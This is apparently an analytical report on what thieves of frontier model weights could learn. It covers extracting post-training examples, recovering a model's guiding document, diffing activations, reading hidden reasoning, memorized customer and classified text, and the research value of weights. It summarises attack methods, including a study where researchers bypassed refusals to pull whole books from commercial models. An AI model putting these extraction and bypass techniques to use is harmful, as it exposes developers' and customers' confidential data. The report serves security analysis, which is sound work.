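Barbero and colleagues tested the idea on OLMo 2, an open-weight model whose developers also published its post-training data. The largest post-training set held about 939,000 questions and answers. The researchers generated a million texts with the 13-billion-parameter version and looked for the nearest real example to each. They measured nearness with an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A similarity score of 1 means the lists are identical, and they counted anything above 0.95 as memorized.

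In one case the model wrote a multiple-choice question asking for the value of 12³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432. The training set contained the same question with the same correct option, 5184, but different wrong options. The two versions had an embedding similarity score of 0.986. Letter-by-letter matching gave 0.699, below the usual cutoff of 0.9, so this near-copy would have counted as new text. Barbero and colleagues conservatively estimate that letter-by-letter matching missed at least nine in ten of the examples they could extract.

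The researchers chose the 0.95 threshold by reading samples, and similarity in meaning is weaker evidence than a verbatim match. A model that has seen a lot of school arithmetic will write questions close to some of the 939,000 examples whether or not it memorized any. The gap between prompts is modest but informative. The average best score was 0.892 when the model started from the marker for a user's turn and 0.857 when it started from the general marker for a new text. Barbero and colleagues also found that the model was much more likely to repeat examples that resembled text from earlier stages of training. So an extracted question is good evidence that the developer used material of that kind, but weaker evidence that the developer used it in post-training.

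Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning, reproduced some of its training questions word for word. Researchers had expected reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards well-scored answers, to leave less training data in the weights, because the model isn't rewarded for writing the question. Training raised the probability that the model would write certain questions from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. At 10⁻⁵, the model produces a given question once in 100,000 attempts on average, whereas at 10⁻¹¹ the same number of attempts has about a one-in-a-million chance of producing it.

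The researchers offer an explanation that they call speculation. A training step that makes the right answer A more likely after question Q also changes the probability of Q itself, by roughly

change in log P(Q) ≈ η ∇log P(A | Q) · ∇log P(Q)

where η is the learning rate. If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, their product is positive, and the question becomes more likely as a side effect.

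Barbero and colleagues tested whether the extracted examples could replace the original data, which was the most useful test for a rival. They trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model on about 930,000 of these examples and compared it with one trained on the original data.

| Benchmark | Original data | Extracted data |
|---|---|---|
| School maths word problems (GSM8K) | 73.8% | 78.5% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 61.2% | 60.5% |
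| Competition maths (MATH) | 20.8% | 17.1% |
| Following precise instructions (IFE) | 66.2% | 50.3% |

On four other benchmarks the extracted data did about as well or slightly better, but the results table omits the base model before post-training, so some of the similarity may come from what the base model had already learned. The researchers also used Gemini 2.5, a much stronger model, to filter and process the extracted examples.

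The 16-point drop in instruction following suggests that such samples can misrepresent a developer's priorities. Barbero and colleagues suspect that their method produced too few instruction-following examples. A thief who assumed that the extracted mixture reflected the developers' effort would have underestimated how much OLMo 2's developers cared about instructions. None of the eight benchmarks measured refusals, so the experiment doesn't show how much safety training could be recovered this way.

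A thief would also lack the real dataset, which Barbero and colleagues used to tell near-copies from questions the model had invented. The thief would have a million plausible questions and could only guess which were real by looking for ones the model writes repeatedly or by using the unreliable membership tests.

### Reciting a guiding document

Some developers train a model on a long statement of how it should behave. Anthropic confirmed about a week after releasing Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 that a user, Richard Weiss, had recovered such a statement from the model. Weiss had noticed that when Claude listed its system message (the standing instructions that come before a conversation), it sometimes included a section called "soul_overview". The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude’s character* describes the text as detailed guidance on Claude's character,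 ethics and view of itself. It is 14,000 tokens long, or around 10,000 words, according to WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Confirms ‘Soul Document’ Used to Train Claude 4.5 Opus Character* (2025).

Language models often invent plausible system messages, so Weiss had to rule that out. By his account, quoted in Willison (2025), he regenerated the response ten times and the only change was one missing parenthetical remark. If a model improvises and gives each token a high average probability of 0.9, the chance that a second run repeats the same 1,000 tokens is about 0.9^1000, or 10⁻⁴⁶. If the model has memorized the passage and gives each token a probability of 0.9999, the chance is about 90%. This argument holds only if the software chooses tokens with some randomness, because without it a model repeats even an invented text word for word.

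Weiss did all this without the weights. Someone who had them could compute the probability the model assigns to every token, and so see which passages it has memorized and where it is filling gaps. A thief who also had the base model could check when the text was introduced. If the base model assigns the document a low probability and the finished model assigns it a high one, the developer introduced it between the two.

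But word-for-word stability shows only that the model memorized a text, and is weak evidence of what the text was for. Outsiders learned its purpose when Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the document was real and that the company had used it in training. A thief could hardly ask the developer for such confirmation. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) reported that Anthropic published its full constitution for Claude in January 2026, at more than 35,000 tokens. The difference in length doesn't measure how much Weiss missed, since Anthropic may have extended the document in the meantime.

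Publishing the text also removed most of the reason to steal it. A thief would learn more from a company that keeps its principles private, or from an internal model trained on different rules from the public one.

### Comparing a model's activity before and after fine-tuning

When a model reads text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A thief who has both the base model and a fine-tuned version can run the same text through both and compare their activations, which researchers call model diffing. This shows how the two models process a text, unlike subtracting one model's weights from the other's.

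Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, used 10,000 ordinary web texts that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions j, they calculated

δⱼ = average over the texts of (hⱼ after fine-tuning − hⱼ before)

where hⱼ is the activation list in the middle layer. They then translated δⱼ into words, by inserting it into a prompt that makes the model name the token it represents. They also added a multiple of δⱼ to the model's activations while it answered unrelated requests, which pushed the answers towards the subject of the fine-tuning. One model had learned to give risky financial advice. Asked for a clean joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about tripling the risk and buying high-growth stocks.

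To score the method without relying on their own impressions, the team had GPT-5 investigate 33 fine-tuned models of 1 to 32 billion parameters and say what each had been trained for. Some had learned false facts, for example, and others had learned to hide a secret word. GPT-5 could send the models a limited number of prompts, and another AI model graded its conclusions.

| What GPT-5 had to work with | Found the broad aim | Found most of the details |
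|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| No activation differences, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

These results are less worrying for a developer because frontier post-training differs from the training in the experiment. When Minder and colleagues applied the method to ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects at once, they found minimal traces or none. They think narrow training leaves traces because the examples all share one idea, and the model lowers its error by keeping that idea always active. Mixing in unrelated text weakened the traces. Once half of the fine-tuning set was web text, no GPT-5 investigator averaged above 2 out of 5, the grade for finding only the broad subject.

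A thief with the base and final versions of a frontier model would therefore probably learn little about its general post-training from this method, which would be better at finding a narrow final round of training. In a test on five sets of false facts, GPT-5 identified the subject about equally well whether the comparison began from the base model or from the chat model, so the earlier chat training did not hide the signal. The method might reveal extra training that a developer gave one version of a model for a single customer or subject. Minder and colleagues cite earlier work that detected some effects of chat training with more elaborate tools, which train another network to find features that only one of the two models has. If the simple method finds nothing, it may have missed changes that are there.

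### Reasoning that customers don't see

Many recent models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Commercial services usually hide this text or show only a summary. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI advises anyone building on gpt-oss to do the same, because the raw text may contain harmful content or reveal instructions the operator meant to keep private. In OpenAI's own products, a separate summarizer model reviews the reasoning and blocks harmful parts.

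Companies also hide their models' reasoning to make the models harder to distil. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from an industry body, describes reasoning traces as a prime target for people who want to copy a model's abilities. In October 2026 the security firm Xint disclosed a flaw, since fixed, that had exposed OpenAI's hidden reasoning to customers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*. In OpenAI's own tests, reported in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, automated attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

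Someone running a stolen copy doesn't need any of these attacks to read the model's reasoning. The programmer Armin Ronacher points out that reasoning is ordinary text, which the model writes before its final answer, with markers to show where each part starts. The developer's software uses the markers to find the reasoning and withhold it from users. The developer can't leave the reasoning out of the weights, because the model produces each token of the answer from the tokens before it, including the reasoning. Anyone whose copy answers as well as the original can therefore read its reasoning.

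A model trained by deliberative alignment tends to mention rules when it reasons about a borderline request, so a rival could collect those rules by asking about hundreds of subjects. But the model can invent rules, and OpenAI warns in the gpt-oss model card that the raw reasoning may include policy language that doesn't match OpenAI's real policies. A rule that appears in answers to many differently worded questions is more likely to come from training than one that appears once, though a model can repeat the same invention.

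The traces also show how the developer trained the model to work. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to call tools, including a web browser and a Python environment, in the middle of its reasoning. It also trained the model to reason at three levels of effort, which the operator selects with a phrase in the system message. Raw traces from a secret model could reveal which tools it was trained to use. They include abandoned approaches and corrections, which a summary or final answer mostly leaves out.

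An OpenAI experiment gives some idea of how much the hidden reasoning adds. The company trained two copies of a student model on a stronger model's work in programming and defensive security. One copy saw the stronger model's exact reasoning, and the other saw only the summaries, answers and tool use that a customer would see. After the first round of training, the copy with the exact reasoning usually did better. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that after further training it was ahead only when both copies could use the largest amount of computing tested, and behind when they had less. OpenAI still argues that hiding the reasoning limits the spread of hacking skills, though it has an interest in saying so. The mixed result suggests that raw reasoning traces are useful to a rival but not decisive.

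### Judging and copying the developer's safety work

A rival with a running copy can get a fair picture of what the developer worried about by mapping which subjects the model refuses, how cautious it is in each, how often it refuses harmless requests, and whether it applies the same standards in every language. A customer could map only some of this.

It is harder to tell which weaknesses the developer knew about. A gap in the refusals looks the same in the weights whether the developer missed it, ran out of time, or decided that a classifier outside the model would cover it. A rival testing a stolen copy of GPT-6 Astra without its outer filters might wrongly conclude that OpenAI had taken hacking lightly. The rival could also overrate the safety training, since a model that refuses everything on a test list may have learned little more than the list's usual phrasing. The weights contain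 only one layer of the developer's safety work, so they are not enough to judge its overall quality.

Some of the good methods are already public, so copying them doesn't require theft. OpenAI has described deliberative alignment, and Anthropic released its constitution under a licence that lets anybody reuse it. Stolen weights give a thief an advantage by revealing training examples, though the experiments by Barbero and colleagues probably overstate it. They used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen2.5 model on 57,000 maths problems, extracted problems from it, and trained a fresh copy of the same base model on 57,000 of those. The new model did about as well as the original on four maths benchmarks. But the researchers already had the right base model, training algorithm and number of examples. A thief would have to guess the last two and would often be working with a base model of a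 different design.

Mathematics is also the easy case, because a program can check the answer. Judging whether a reply about a dangerous chemical was careful enough takes a grader, either a person or another model that has been given the policy. The grader's instructions determine what the model being trained learns, but its weights contain neither those instructions nor the filters that removed bad examples.

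Even a perfectly recovered document doesn't show how the developer used it in training. Askell confirmed that Anthropic had trained Claude on its document, but a developer could do that by having the model read the text itself, by generating thousands of conversations that follow it, or by having a grader score answers against it. Any of these methods could produce a model that follows the document, and perhaps one that can recite it. Reasoning traces are similarly ambiguous. The training data for Open-Reasoner-Zero contained only questions and answers, and the model developed its reasoning during training, but someone reading its traces could easily assume that its developers had written examples.

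The missing training procedure matters most to a rival that wants different behaviour. A stolen American model comes with the American company's refusals built in. If a Chinese developer wanted its own next model to refuse a different list of things just as reliably, it would need to know how the American company trained those refusals, or work out a method by experiment.

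## Sensitive text the model has memorized

Extracted training examples and recited principles mostly expose the developer. The weights may also hold text that belongs to its customers, such as a ministry's reports or a bank's emails, and a thief could learn information from it that is unrelated to AI. A customer's risk depends on how its text reached the model, how often a version of the model was trained on it, and whether the thief took that version.

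### Why a model stores some passages and not others

Training can lower a model's error on a passage by teaching it general patterns, such as grammar or arithmetic, that make many passages easier to predict, or by storing something specific to that passage in its weights. If a contract contains a nine-digit reference number, for example, general patterns help the model predict the wording, but nothing else in the training data helps with the digits. A model that predicts them correctly must have stored them.

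A model doesn't necessarily memorize an unusual passage, because a single small training step seldom stores a nine-digit number in the weights. Repetition matters far more. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found in 2022 that language models generate a passage that appears ten times in the training data about a thousand times as often as one that appears once. Sensitive text repeats more than people might expect, since offices keep multiple drafts of a report and forwarded emails include the earlier exchange.

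In another 2022 study, Carlini and colleagues found that larger models could complete more of their training text than smaller ones. Timing matters too, because later training steps partly overwrite what earlier ones stored. A document the model saw once, months before the end of training, should be harder to recover than one from the final week. Post-training and customer fine-tuning come last, which is one reason to worry more about text from those stages than about pretraining text.

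### What researchers have extracted

In 2021 Carlini and colleagues showed that outsiders could extract training text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They generated 600,000 passages with it, picked out 1,800 that looked memorized, and confirmed that 604 were in the training data. Some contained the names, phone numbers and email addresses of real people, and some had appeared in only one training document.

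The usual test for memorization today takes 100 tokens of known training text, gives the model the first 50, and counts a success only if the model produces the other 50 exactly. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the standard method in both research and developers' own reports. It is useful for comparing models, but the tester must already have the text, and a thief mostly wants text they don't have.

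Nasr and colleagues came closer to the thief's position in 2023 by getting an early version of ChatGPT to produce training text without supplying any of it. According to Ahmed and colleagues, Nasr's team counted only passages of at least 50 tokens that exactly matched a large collection of text that OpenAI had probably used. Suppose a model that hasn't memorized a passage gives each correct token an average probability of 0.135, which corresponds to a loss of 2. The chance of getting 50 in a row right is then about 10⁻⁴³. Unless the passage is predictable, like a numbered list, a match that long is practically proof of memorization.

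In 2025 Cooper and colleagues extracted whole copyrighted books almost word for word from Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, starting from a short opening passage. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues then tried the same with four commercial models in August and September 2025. They supplied little more than a book's opening sentence and compared everything the model wrote afterwards with the real text. Their measure joins matching passages that are a few words apart, but it counts only the matching words and ignores any matching passage shorter than 100 words. The table gives their results for the first Harry Potter novel.

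| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-verbatim passage | Cost of the long extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The extraction results are each model's best single run, with different settings for each model, so they don't rank the models by risk. Claude and GPT-4.1 both refused at first, and the researchers had to bypass the refusals. GPT-4.1 refused again after the first chapter, so its 4% is weak evidence of how much of the book its weights hold. Somebody with the weights wouldn't face the filters that run outside the model and could recover at least as much.

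Claude also produced more than 94% of three other books, *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, but most attempts on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. The researchers mainly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorized heavily. Even so, they could not get any of the four models to continue *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel, past its opening. Famous novels are close to the best case for extraction, because copies and quotations of them are all over the internet. A company's confidential memo might appear in the training data once or not at all.

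### How much text the weights can hold

Morris and colleagues, who developed the SELECT method, point out that a trillion-parameter model takes up about 2 terabytes, while the examples a developer uses to fine-tune it may come to less than 1 gigabyte. They suggest that a model can easily memorize its fine-tuning set even if it is too small to memorize its pretraining data.

To find out how much room there is, a largely different team, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on random tokens. They drew each token from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits of information, and a sequence of 64 tokens carried 704 bits. Random tokens follow no pattern, so a model can predict them only by storing them. For N sequences of S tokens from a vocabulary of size V, the amount stored is

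memorized bits = N × S × log₂ V − bits still needed to write down the data with the model's help

The total amount memorized grew as the researchers added data, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a million parameters would have room for about 5,100 of these sequences. Training at 32 bits per weight instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits did not store data.

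Other estimates are lower. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found 2 bits per parameter using artificial facts that each model saw 1,000 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the random-data approach in a different set-up and found about 0.8. Some of the gap probably comes from differences in what each experiment counted and how it trained the models. Training may not store data as efficiently as possible, so all of these figures are lower bounds on what the weights could hold.

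The conclusion is the same at either end of the range. K2-Horizon has 379 billion parameters, so it can store 171 gigabytes at 3.6 bits per parameter, or 38 gigabytes at 0.8. At a loss of 2 nats per token, a model that knows the general patterns of language still needs about 2.9 bits to identify each token. The table applies that figure to K2-Horizon's 15.1 trillion pretraining tokens and to a customer's gigabyte of text, about 250 million tokens.

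| Text | Storage needed | Share of capacity at 3.6 bits | Share of capacity at 0.8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | 5.4 TB | 3,200% | 14,400% |
| Customer dataset | 90 MB | 0.05% | 0.24% |

Even on the generous estimate, the pretraining text is 32 times larger than the model could memorize, while the customer's data would use a negligible share of its capacity. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a similar result for facts, in which one team estimated that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorize all of Wikidata, a public database, after seeing it 100 times.

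But a model with room for a text hasn't necessarily stored it. In the random-token experiments, each model trained for a million steps on 2,048 sequences at a time, so it would have trained on each sequence in a 16,000-sequence dataset about 128,000 times. Fine-tuning usually makes only a few passes through the data, and the SELECT experiments used three. A customer's dataset fits easily within the model's capacity, but after three passes the model will probably have stored the repeated parts much better than the rest.

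Morris and colleagues also trained models on real, deduplicated web text. Models trained on very small sets could complete every training sequence from its first 32 tokens. Models trained on large sets completed training text no more often than text they had never seen, so any training text the researchers could still extract came from general skill at predicting text. This fits with the book results, because the average web page appears once in training data and Harry Potter appears many times. However, the models were small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters.

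A thief can also lose stored text by compressing the model. *Physics of Language Models* found that shrinking the weights to 8 bits each did not reduce capacity, but shrinking them to 4 bits cut it from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7. Those models had been filled to capacity, so a model with spare room might lose less. A thief who shrank K2-Horizon to 190 gigabytes to run it on fewer chips might have a copy that wrote good software but recited documents badly. Splitting a model into 32 experts had less effect, reducing capacity only by a factor of 1.3, although the model used just 8.8% of its weights at a time.

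### Four routes for customer data

Customer text can reach a model in four ways, and only some of them put it into the weights.

| Route | What happens to the text | Could it be in a stolen copy of the main model? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | It ends up in the huge collection that the base model learns from | Yes, mostly where it repeats |
| Shared post-training | The developer uses it to train the model that everybody gets | Yes, and more easily, because the dataset is small and comes late |
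| Customer-specific model or adapter | The developer trains a separate copy, or a small add-on, for one customer | No, unless the thief takes that version too |
| Retrieval | Software finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt | No |

Confidential text would mostly reach pretraining by accident, for example because somebody posted it on a public website or published a stolen archive. Whether customers' data is used in post-training depends on the developer's policy. In their 2025 terms for business customers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all said that they would not train on business data by default. But in 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic could train on consumers' conversations unless the user opted out, so an employee who pasted a contract into a personal account might have made it available for post-training without the employer knowing.

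The American military uses commercial models under separate arrangements. The Defense Department's platform for unclassified work, GenAI.mil, had more than 1.7 million users when ChatGPT joined it in August 2026, according to Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026). OpenAI says that data on the platform stays isolated within the government environment and does not train its "public or commercial models". That wording wouldn't rule out training a separate government model on the data. Navy guidance also forbids users to enter personal or health information, which leaves less to leak if they comply.

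Contract records suggest that sensitive text could also enter a model through military test datasets. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes agreements from July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, worth up to $200 million each. They allow the companies to receive test datasets for military uses, along with briefings on missions and threats, and mention "iterative refinement of frontier AI models". Test datasets are meant for evaluation, and the article doesn't show that any company trained on one. But a developer that adjusts a model until it passes a test might be tempted to train on similar questions. If the real questions got into the training set, the model's weights could contain a description of what the military wanted to know.

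A customer that wants a model to learn from its documents can have its own version. The cheapest way is usually an adapter. The developer freezes the main model and trains two narrow arrays, A and B, for each large array W that it wants to adjust. The software then uses

W + A × B

K2-Horizon's 6,144 × 6,144 query array has 37.7 million weights. The adapter's two arrays, A at 6,144 × 16 and B at 16 × 6,144, add about 197,000. Adapting every attention array in the model's 61 layers takes 38 million weights, or 76 megabytes. If the estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter carries over to adapters, which is a guess, this adapter could hold about 17 megabytes of information. At 2.9 bits per token, that is roughly 35 million words, enough for most customers' archives.

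An intruder who copied only the main model would have none of this text. But a machine that serves the customer also needs the adapter, so an intruder there could copy both. Some developers permanently add A × B to the main weights to make the model run faster. The result is a full-sized file in which nothing marks the customer's part, although a thief who also had the original weights could isolate that part by subtracting them.

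Retrieval doesn't change the model's weights. The documents stay in a database, and the software copies the relevant ones into the prompt for each question. A thief who took the weights would learn nothing about the documents. An intruder on the serving machine might still find documents in its memory or logs, but that would be ordinary data theft, and studying the model wouldn't help.

### Training on classified data

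Commercial models on classified networks have so far processed secret documents without being trained on them, so a copy of their weights contains no classified text. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put the technology of seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, on classified networks, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies* (2026).

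The Pentagon is discussing plans to let companies such as OpenAI and xAI train military versions of their models on classified material, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Surveillance reports and battlefield assessments could then shape the weights. Training would take place in accredited data centres, and the department would keep ownership of the data, which company staff would see only in rare cases and with security clearance. An official said the Pentagon would first test how well the models did with unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images. Earlier contracts covered only older image-recognition models and commercially available data.

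These would be separate versions, as Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data* also notes, so a thief who took OpenAI's public model would not get them. The department's plan therefore follows the third route. It keeps secrets out of the file the company runs for everyone, but it creates a new file that a foreign intelligence service would badly want. Nobody could list exactly what such a model had memorized, so the cautious rule would be to protect the weights as carefully as the most secret document used in training.

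The Pentagon wants several AI suppliers, which could increase the number of weight files that contain its sensitive text. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department was moving its classified work off Anthropic's models in September, and that Emil Michael, its head of research and engineering, called relying on a single model a mistake. If the department trained three companies' models on the same reports, an intruder would have three sets of weights to search for the reports' text.

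### The developer's own documents

A developer has good reason to train a model on its own code, research notes and internal discussions, because the model could then help staff better. This training would also make the weights more useful to a rival who stole them, because the model might reproduce information that can't normally be recovered from weights, such as write-ups of failed experiments, optimizer settings and the instructions for generating synthetic text.

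Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' safeguards include controls on using algorithmic insights as training data. Their main principle is compartmentalization, which means splitting up information so that few people and machines hold all of it. Training a model on every team's documents works against this, because a single weight file then contains traces of information the company had kept separate. Algorithmic insights are also compact, and important ones come up repeatedly in code comments, meeting notes and reports. Models memorize this kind of short, often repeated text best.

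The RAND study allows for a company that protects its weights at the fourth of five security levels and its insights only at the second, if it thinks the weights are the likelier target. But if a model was trained on internal research, stealing its weights could also expose the insights, so it would make more sense to ask whether the weights are secure enough to protect both. Outsiders can seldom tell whether a developer has trained a model on its research notes. A thief could get an idea by asking the model about projects the company has never announced, though the answers might be made up.

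### Telling a memory from an invention

Language models can write convincing documents about events that never happened, and official reports have a standard format that is easy to imitate. So a thief who gets a plausible intelligence report out of a stolen model has learned very little until something ties it to a real report.

Morris and colleagues argue that producing a text doesn't prove that a model memorized it. A model that correctly answers "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" may have seen the 31-digit answer or may have calculated it. Their test compares the model with a reference model that knows the general patterns but not the particular text. Leaving out cases where the reference model does better, the amount memorized is

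memorized bits = log₂ p(text | model under study) − log₂ p(text | reference model)

A reference model can only guess the nine-digit contract number, so it gives the right digits a probability of about one in a billion, which means they take about 30 bits to encode. If the model under study gives them a probability of one half, they take only 1 bit, so it has memorized about 29 bits. For the digits of 2¹⁰⁰, the difference between the two models would be close to zero if both can calculate them. The researchers used a larger model trained on more text as their reference. A thief could use another company's open-weight model, whose training data is unlikely to include the same customer's files.

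The formula needs a text to test, and a thief without the original can test only what the model wrote. A high probability is weaker evidence in this case, because models can also assign high probability to text they have made up. Outside information is better evidence. For example, a date that matches an intercepted message or a serial number that fits a known pattern would be hard to invent. A state with other sources of intelligence can therefore make much better use of a partly memorized document than a criminal can.

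As a control in their book experiments, Ahmed and colleagues tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after the training data for all four models had been collected, and none of the models could continue it. For the opening of *A Game of Thrones*, GPT-4.1 invented a scene with the same characters and events and some of the same images, including a pale shape among the trees. The researchers classed it as not extracted because it contained no matching passage long enough to count. The model reproduced the story without the wording, as someone who had read only a detailed summary might. An intelligence analyst may find this kind of memory more useful than verbatim recall, because the content of a secret report matters more than its wording, but it is harder to verify.

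Even if the model really did memorize a passage about a ministry's plans, the passage could have come from a newspaper, a forum rumour or a novel. As with a guiding document, checking the base model can show whether the passage came from the customer's data. A real document that the model memorized word for word can also be wrong.

### What three defences buy and cost

Deduplication, or removing repeated text before training, is the cheapest defence. On the 2022 figures, cutting ten copies of a passage to one should reduce how often a model generates it by a factor of about a thousand. It also saves the computing power needed to train on the repeats. But programs catch exact copies more easily than rewordings, so successive drafts of a report may all stay in the training data. Cutting text into pieces can also create duplicates. Morris and colleagues found that 1–2% of sequences became duplicates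 when they shortened those in an already cleaned web collection to 64 tokens. Deduplication also doesn't help when a developer trains on the same text repeatedly, because fine-tuning on a customer's files ten times exposes the model to them as often as training once on ten copies.

Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee. It limits how much any one record can change the result of training. For every possible outcome,

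P(outcome | record included) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome | record left out) + δ

where ε sets the strength of the protection and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. In practice the training program caps how far any single record can push the weights at each step and then adds random noise. Suppose ε is 2, so e^ε is about 7.4. If a model that never saw the contract would produce its nine-digit number once in a billion attempts, a model that did see it would produce the number at most about 7.4 times in a billion. The guarantee holds whatever the thief does with the weights.

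Differential privacy's guarantee covers only a single record, however. With an ε of 2 per record, the bound for a number that appears in 50 records rises to 100, which is no protection, so differential privacy needs deduplication to work well. It also makes models less capable. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters that it had pretrained from scratch with an ε of 2 for each passage of 1,024 tokens. Google found no detectable memorization in it, but put its abilities roughly level with those of models trained without differential privacy five years earlier. A frontier developer is unlikely to accept that loss in its main model, though it might be worth it for a customer's small fine-tuning job.

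Separate adapters protect customers by keeping their text out of the shared weights. At 76 megabytes each, adapters for 1,000 customers would take up 76 gigabytes, about a tenth of K2-Horizon's size, so storage is a minor expense. The main drawbacks are that the shared model learns nothing from the customers' data, and that the developer has 1,000 extra files to guard, any of which may hold one customer's secrets in concentrated form. When a customer leaves, though, the developer can delete its adapter in seconds, while reliably removing the same text from a shared model would mean training the model again without it.

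## How much the findings help a rival developer

Knowledge about the model itself is useful mainly to people who build AI systems or plan around them, whereas a stolen ministry report is useful to almost any thief who can read it. People disagree about how useful knowledge of the model is.

Banerjee argues that stealing weights brings few research insights, because weights reveal little beyond the architecture. He makes exceptions for a model that keeps learning while in use and for a model trained on its developer's internal documents, since a thief could prompt the second to reveal trade secrets. A commenter on his post doubts the second exception, because today's frontier models don't reveal how their developers trained them. But the commenter thinks the architecture itself can supply insights, and that a thief might also work out some of the training data.

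The dispute is partly about what counts as an insight. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include architectural designs and new ways of cleaning or curating data, so the reader is right to count architecture. The data mix is less clear, because their definition leaves out raw datasets, and a finding that 3% of the text was French shows the result of a data strategy but not the strategy itself.

### Which insights leave a trace

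Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list examples of each type of insight, all of which have been public for a long time. The table sorts some of these examples by whether they leave a trace in the weights. The last column is the author's judgement.

| Type of insight | Examples | What the weights show |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Transformer attention, mixture of experts | Most of it |
| Stable training | The Adam optimizer, capping the size of each step, normalization | Normalization, which usually has its own scaling weights |
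| Efficient training | Splitting the optimizer's records across chips, low-precision arithmetic | Almost nothing |
| Scaling laws | How much text to use for a model of a given size | The size, but not the amount of text |
| Data strategy | Removing duplicates, filtering, synthetic instructions | Rough shares and some near-copies |
| Post-training | Learning from human preferences, training a separate model to check answers | The resulting behaviour, rarely the method |
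| Serving | Faster attention code, grouping requests into batches | Nothing, though stolen serving code would |

Banerjee is mostly right by number of rows, but some rows are more valuable than others. The row that the weights reveal best includes the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

One way to value an insight is to convert it into months of ordinary progress. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months in language models from 2012 to 2023. An insight that makes training g times as efficient is then worth

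months of progress ≈ 8 × log₂ g

A design that needs 10% less computation gives an efficiency gain (g) of about 1.11, worth about five weeks of progress. One that halves the computation is worth eight months. A rival with a tenth of the victim's computing power would need a tenfold gain to make up the difference, or about 27 months of progress. These conversions are rough because the eight-month figure is an average from a period that ended in 2023. Still, they suggest that most single design details are worth weeks, and that only a rare one would change a rival's position.

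Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that stolen weights give a thief a usable model immediately, whereas an insight can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had stolen the core techniques before publication would have had no model to run, but could have made any later language model much easier to use. In this respect they consider some insights more valuable than any single model. The research value of stolen weights therefore depends on how many such insights a thief can extract from them.

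### Grading four findings

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe several properties of an insight, three of which matter most to what a rival gains from a theft. Observability is whether outsiders can detect the insight. If they can, nobody needs to steal the weights to get it. Transferability is how well it carries over to other models, chips and tasks. Shelf life is how long it stays valuable, which depends on how soon something better replaces it or someone else discovers it.

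The study doesn't apply these properties to what a thief finds in weights. The grades below are the author's judgement.

| Finding | Observable without the weights | Transferable | Shelf life | Research value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Partly | Mostly | Until somebody publishes the idea | Moderate, or high if it contains a major unpublished idea |
| Post-training | Mostly, through the public service | Methods yes, results less so | Months | Low to moderate |
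| Data mix | Mostly, if the tokenizer is public | Partly | Uncertain | Low |
| Capability level | Mostly, if the model is public | No | Until the next model | Very low |

Architecture ranks first because the weights show it almost exactly and a rival can test it on a small model. Outsiders can infer part of a design from a service's speed and output. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention researchers who recovered token tables from OpenAI models through ordinary access, but they couldn't get the rest that way. The grade is only moderate because many designs are already public. DeepSeek described V4-Pro's four parallel copies of each token's numbers in its own paper, so a thief who had stolen the model would have lost that advantage when the paper came out. Plain dimensions are even less useful, since developers sometimes copy them, as K2-Horizon's did.

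Whether architecture deserves the higher grade depends on what closed developers are hiding, which outsiders don't know. If OpenAI or Anthropic has an unpublished design that halves the cost of training, the weights would probably contain signs of it, but they would contain very little of an advantage that comes from cleaner data and thousands of small fixes.

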